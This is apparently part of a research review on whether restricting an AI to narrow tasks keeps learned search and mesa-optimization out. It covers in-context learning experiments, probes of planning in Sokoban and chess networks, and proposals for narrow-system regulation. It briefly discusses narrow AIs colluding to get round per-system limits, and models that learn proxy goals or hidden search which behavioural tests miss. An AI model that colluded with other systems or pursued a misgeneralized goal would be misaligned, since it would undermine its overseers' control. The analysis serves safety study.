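### General and specialised systems

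General models have clearly beaten narrow ones in mathematics and coding. Michaud and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best models in both fields could also answer questions about Roman history, home cooking and medical diagnosis. A developer of a task-restricted system for either field would have to compete with them.

Specialists have done much better in some scientific fields. Aguirre pointed out in March 2025 that some of the most capable systems for scientific prediction, games, speech and images were fairly narrow. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. General models have improved enormously since then, so his examples are stronger evidence that specialists can excel with little computation than that they still lead everywhere. Predicting a protein's structure also suits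 task restriction unusually well because it has one input and one answer, with no long sequence of actions to plan.

General models can also use specialized systems such as AlphaFold as tools. The specialized systems stay in use, but a general model chooses and combines their services, whereas the 2019 proposal was meant to work without one.

Some researchers favour narrow systems for reasons that don't depend on preventing internal search. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dangerous loss of control requires an AI to combine intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Developers can limit its intelligence by training it on a small dataset for one task or by distilling it from a general model. They can also restrict its actions to one domain, such as driving a car or operating a drug-discovery robot, and have a separate AI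 without goals of its own check whether a proposed action could cause harm. Bengio and colleagues claim that the risk may then become small enough to accept, not that it disappears. Their argument is more robust than the 2019 one because it could hold even for a mesa-optimizer. A driving system that searches through possible routes is much less worrying if it knows about little except roads and can only steer, accelerate and brake.

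They also warn that narrow AIs could collude, in which case limits on each system would not fully limit the group. Drexler considers collusion fragile and expects differences between systems to disrupt it. Those differences are harder to count on if every service is a fine-tuned copy of the same general model. Training separate networks on different narrow data is more expensive, but it has the advantage that the networks should have less in common.

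Aguirre accepts that assembling a system from understandable parts may take more engineering than training one huge network, and would use regulation to change developers' incentives. His proposal caps the computation for training a model at 10²⁷ operations, a limit above any system of the time, and the speed of running it at 10²⁰ operations per second. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even without proof of negligence. Developers who could show that their system was narrow, weak or passive would be exempt from this liability. Aguirre argues that such rules would make the safer path "also the more practical one".

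This is a more realistic answer to the competitive problem than hoping narrow systems will outcompete general ones without help. The liability rules would give companies a financial reason to accept some loss of performance, while the caps would limit how far ahead a general model could get. Aguirre admits that better algorithms could make the caps less effective over time, and the scheme depends on governments adopting and enforcing it.

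The rules would not require task restriction as Hubinger and colleagues describe it. Aguirre suggests that a developer might spend half its permitted computing budget on general training and half on a few specialities. A company could also build an optimizer that satisfies his definition of a narrow system. His example of a capable system that is narrow and very controllable is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which chooses its moves with the help of a tree search that its designers built in. Go is also one of the games that the 2019 paper lists as favouring search.

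## Checking whether learned search was kept out

If the argument for task restriction is right, a model trained on few tasks will rely on stored responses, while a model trained on many will learn a general procedure. Since 2019, researchers have tested part of this prediction on small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and have looked inside game-playing networks for signs of planning.

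### Few tasks and many tasks

The best support for the proposal comes from an experiment in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the input, without any change to the model's parameters. Here each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each example paired an input x, also eight numbers, with a target y, which was the sum of the numbers in x weighted by w, plus some noise. The model saw up to 16 examples and had to predict each target from its input and the examples before it. The researchers drew M tasks before training and used only those, with fresh inputs and noise every time. M therefore measures task diversity exactly, which is rarely possible with real training data.

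They compared the transformer with two ideal estimators. The first knows the M training tasks and assumes that every problem is one of them. It estimates w as a weighted average of the known tasks:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²).

Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The tasks that fit the examples best get most of the weight. No method can do better on the training tasks, but this one does badly on tasks outside the list. The second estimator, ridge regression, knows only the bell-shaped distribution from which the researchers drew the tasks. It calculates

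ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs seen so far, y their targets, and I is the identity matrix. It is the best possible method for new tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's errors closely matched those of the first estimator. With more tasks, it gradually became more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a sharper threshold, between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, by training the model more on each task. Below the threshold, extra training made the model rely more on the tasks it had seen. Above it, extra training made the model more like ridge regression, even though relying on the tasks it had seen would have given a lower training error.

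The threshold also depended on the model. A smaller transformer reached it between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Making that model deeper or wider raised the threshold, but widening the larger one had no effect. Stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, lowered the threshold but also made the model less accurate. The lower threshold fits the view that a preference for simple models favours general procedures. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that a larger model can represent more algorithms, including search, but that a smaller one is under more pressure to find a compact policy. The pressure on small models seems to have mattered more in this experiment, so a developer who wants a model to keep to stored responses might do better with a large network than a small one.

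The threshold number of tasks depends on the problem, so a number found for one problem can't be assumed to hold for another. When the researchers lengthened the hidden list from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the threshold rose from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶. They also note that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks.

### Why the switch happens

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (2024), Nguyen and Reddy tested whether a model stops memorizing because it runs out of room. They trained a small transformer to label an item, either by recalling the label from training or by copying it from an earlier example in the input. Largely separate parts of the network learned the two methods, and the outcome depended on which part learned faster rather than on how much the network could memorize. Memorizing takes longer when there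 are more items. If the network memorizes them all first, almost no error is left to drive learning of the copying method. Near the threshold between the two outcomes, at about 10,000 items, the random seed could decide which method a network ended up with.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between error and complexity. A memorized list of tasks becomes more complex as it grows, while a general method does not. Early in training, a model may learn the general method because it is simpler. With enough training, the lower error of the memorized list can outweigh its complexity, so at intermediate task diversity the model may later lose the general method.

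Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence that both speed and capacity matter. They trained transformers on sequences from K random processes and identified two thresholds in K. Below the first, memorization develops faster than the general method. Between the two, the general method appears first and memorization eventually replaces it. Above the second, the network apparently cannot store all the processes, and it keeps the general method no matter how long it trains.

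These results contradict the 2019 formula's implication that longer training never makes a general search procedure less attractive. They also suggest that whether a task counts as "narrow" depends partly on how long the model is trained. A developer who checks a model halfway through training may find a general method that will later disappear. Finding no learned search in a model trained from one random seed is also weak evidence about a model trained from another.

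### Whether in-context learning is mesa-optimization

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes that training a transformer to predict the next item in a sequence gives it an internal form of gradient descent. As the input arrives, the network fits a small temporary model to it by reducing an error, then uses that model to predict. Zheng, Huang and colleagues proved in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) that, under a certain condition on the data, training produces a network that performs one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls the evidence for mesa-optimization overwhelming for simple supervised learning tasks, but finds very little work on more complex ones.

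A network that runs gradient descent on an internal error meets the 2019 definition of an optimizer, although a single step is a very limited search. The networks in the regression experiment qualify less clearly, because ridge regression has a direct formula and a model can match its answers without searching. If anything, the first estimator looks more like search, because it scores a list of candidates by how well they fit. The switch at the threshold is therefore good evidence that training on few tasks keeps a model tied to the tasks it was trained on, but weak evidence that it prevents search. The objective here is also only to fit some examples, whereas Hubinger and colleagues were worried about plans and actions.

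### Planning in a single game

The main counterexample to a simple reading of the proposal is an agent that trained only on Sokoban and learned to plan. Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied this agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Its designers hadn't given it a planning procedure or an explicit model of the game, but its recurrent network processes each position several times before choosing a move.

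Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on those evaluations. They tested for planning in three steps.

First, they looked for plans in the agent's internal activity. They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of this information.

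Second, they watched the plans form. The predicted routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time. In some levels the agent first planned an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, its plans became more accurate. Most of the evidence that it evaluates plans comes from individual examples like these, so this is the least rigorous of the three steps.

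Third, they altered the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' learned patterns to the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and direct the agent towards the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they did the same with patterns from untrained, random probes.

| Layer altered | Agent's route: learned pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: learned pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
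|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with the random patterns varied widely between probes, so the 56.2% for boxes in the first layer is the least impressive figure. Overall, though, the interventions are strong evidence that the agent acts on these plans. The plans also appeared in training at about the same time as the agent became able to solve more levels when given extra time to think.

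*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. Certain channels store the planned pushes, and the connections between them encode how each push changes a box's position, which amounts to part of a world model. When a planned route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the route and erases its last steps, so that another route can emerge. This is a form of backtracking. Neither study isolates a separate objective that the network uses to rank its plans, which the strict definition of a mesa-optimizer requires. But a procedure that extends routes backward from the targets and drops the ones that fail is close enough to that definition that a developer hoping to exclude learned search should count it as a failure.

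Whether the Sokoban agent's planning is a failure of task restriction depends on what counts as narrow. Sokoban, like chess, is a single task only in the ordinary sense. The agent trained on a great many levels, each with its own solution. If every level is a separate situation, N was very large and the 2019 argument correctly predicted the planning. The experiment shows that limiting training to "one task" is not a reliable safeguard, but it does not refute the claim about diversity. A more direct test would train the same agent separately on ten, a thousand and a million levels, and run all three steps each time. Bush and colleagues call for work on which features of training lead to planning.

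Probing is better at finding search than at showing its absence, because researchers have to guess in advance which concepts an agent would plan with. In Sokoban, they can base good guesses on the grid. In a system that handles insurance claims, say, a failed probe might mean only that they looked for the wrong concepts.

### Heuristics and look-ahead in chess

In the 2019 forum thread on whether heuristics could replace search, both sides appealed to chess. The commenter who favoured heuristics expected AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, to play very well even without its built-in tree search. A member of Hubinger's group guessed that it would play at about the level of an International Master, one rank below grandmaster, and suspected that its network was already doing some search internally. The commenter also came to doubt the hash game, the example that had forced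 a concession, and suggested that a network might learn a one-player version with some accuracy or memorize every answer. This doubt is not very persuasive, because the table of answers would be impossibly large and cryptographers design hash functions to leave no usable pattern.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model can play chess without explicit search. They used Stockfish, a leading chess engine that does search, to score 15.3 billion position-move pairs, and trained transformers to predict the scores. Their largest model, with 270 million parameters, scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Memorization can't explain the puzzle results, since only 1.33% of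 the puzzle positions were in the training data.

Search still helped. In a tournament between programs, the model scored 2299, while the version of Stockfish that had supplied its ratings scored 2711. AlphaZero's move-choosing network scored 1777 alone and 2470 with tree search. Increasing the transformer's size from 136 to 270 million parameters added only 40 points. These results support the commenter's view that training can do in advance much of the computation that search would otherwise require, but not the stronger claim that training alone is enough for any level of performance.

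However, "without explicit search" describes only the code that people wrote. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked inside the network of Leela Chess Zero, another strong engine, with its tree search switched off. They chose puzzles that a weaker version of the network failed. A probe could identify the move the player would make after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a random network. Disrupting the network's activity on the square where that later move would land reduced its preference for the correct first move much more than disrupting most other squares did. In a typical case, the probability of the correct first move would fall from 50% to 13%.

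Jenner and colleagues called this look-ahead rather than search because they had examined only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to alternative lines. When Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered for one of two good lines, the network often switched to the other. He also found faint traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves, though the effects varied greatly with the type of position. This behavior is closer to search, but the results don't show how the network compares the lines. Leela's network resembles the one that Ruoss and colleagues trained, so theirs may look ahead too. Its success is therefore not good evidence that heuristics suffice.

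The two sides of the 2019 dispute may both have been partly right, because heuristics and look-ahead can coexist in one network and even conflict. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's network found the correct move in a middle layer but output a different one. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions. In most of them, the correct move involved a sacrifice, and the later layers favoured a safer move. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to weaken this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

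Testing a system only by its behaviour can miss learned search. A tester who saw Leela miss a checkmate in two moves might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it doesn't look ahead. A narrow system could likewise contain a search procedure that its heuristics usually override, but that starts to control its behaviour when conditions change.

### When search appears anyway

If a developer restricts the tasks and still finds that the model is a planner, the next problem is what objective it plans toward. Narrow training can make this problem worse, because the fewer situations training covers, the more objectives fit all of them, as with the maze agent whose doors were always red. Hubinger and colleagues give another example, in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later and nothing else turns it on. An agent whose objective is light and one whose objective is pressing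 buttons will behave identically in that environment.

A little extra variation in the training data may correct this. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough to remove most of the error. The later maze experiments on colour and shape were less reassuring. When the data fit two goals equally well, the random seed can determine which one the model learns, so a developer can't assume that a second training run will produce the same goal as the first.

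Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to prefer narrow tasks. In a complex environment, a model needs a lot of computation to work out how each action affects the base objective. Training can reduce this computation by giving the model simpler proxy goals that usually lead to the same result. For example, if humans cared only about spreading their genes, a child who stubbed a toe would have to work out that this might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than simply disliking pain. In more complex environments, proxies save more computation and there are more of them to choose from.

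Variety can help a model learn the right goal, while complexity encourages it to learn a proxy for that goal. The two often occur together, but a developer can partly separate them. In Sokoban, success is visible on the board as soon as a box reaches a target, so a proxy would save little effort. A developer could keep that direct link between action and score while varying incidental features such as colour. Proxies would be much harder to avoid in a job where the score depends on whether a customer is still satisfied a year later.

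A trained system may not have a single goal to find. In the 2019 thread, the commenter who defended heuristics expected many trained systems to have broad abilities without a clear division between an objective and the machinery that pursues it, much as people are often unsure what they want. Leela's network is a modest example. In 97% of the puzzles where it discarded the correct move, it estimated a higher chance of winning after that move than after the one it chose, so predicting its play from that estimate alone would give the wrong move in these positions.

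If a planner has a fairly stable goal, the Sokoban method suggests a way to look for it. A developer could build levels with the possible goals in different places and, before the agent moves, use the probes to find where its planned routes end. This would reveal more than behaviour alone, but it would still test only the goals the developer had thought of.
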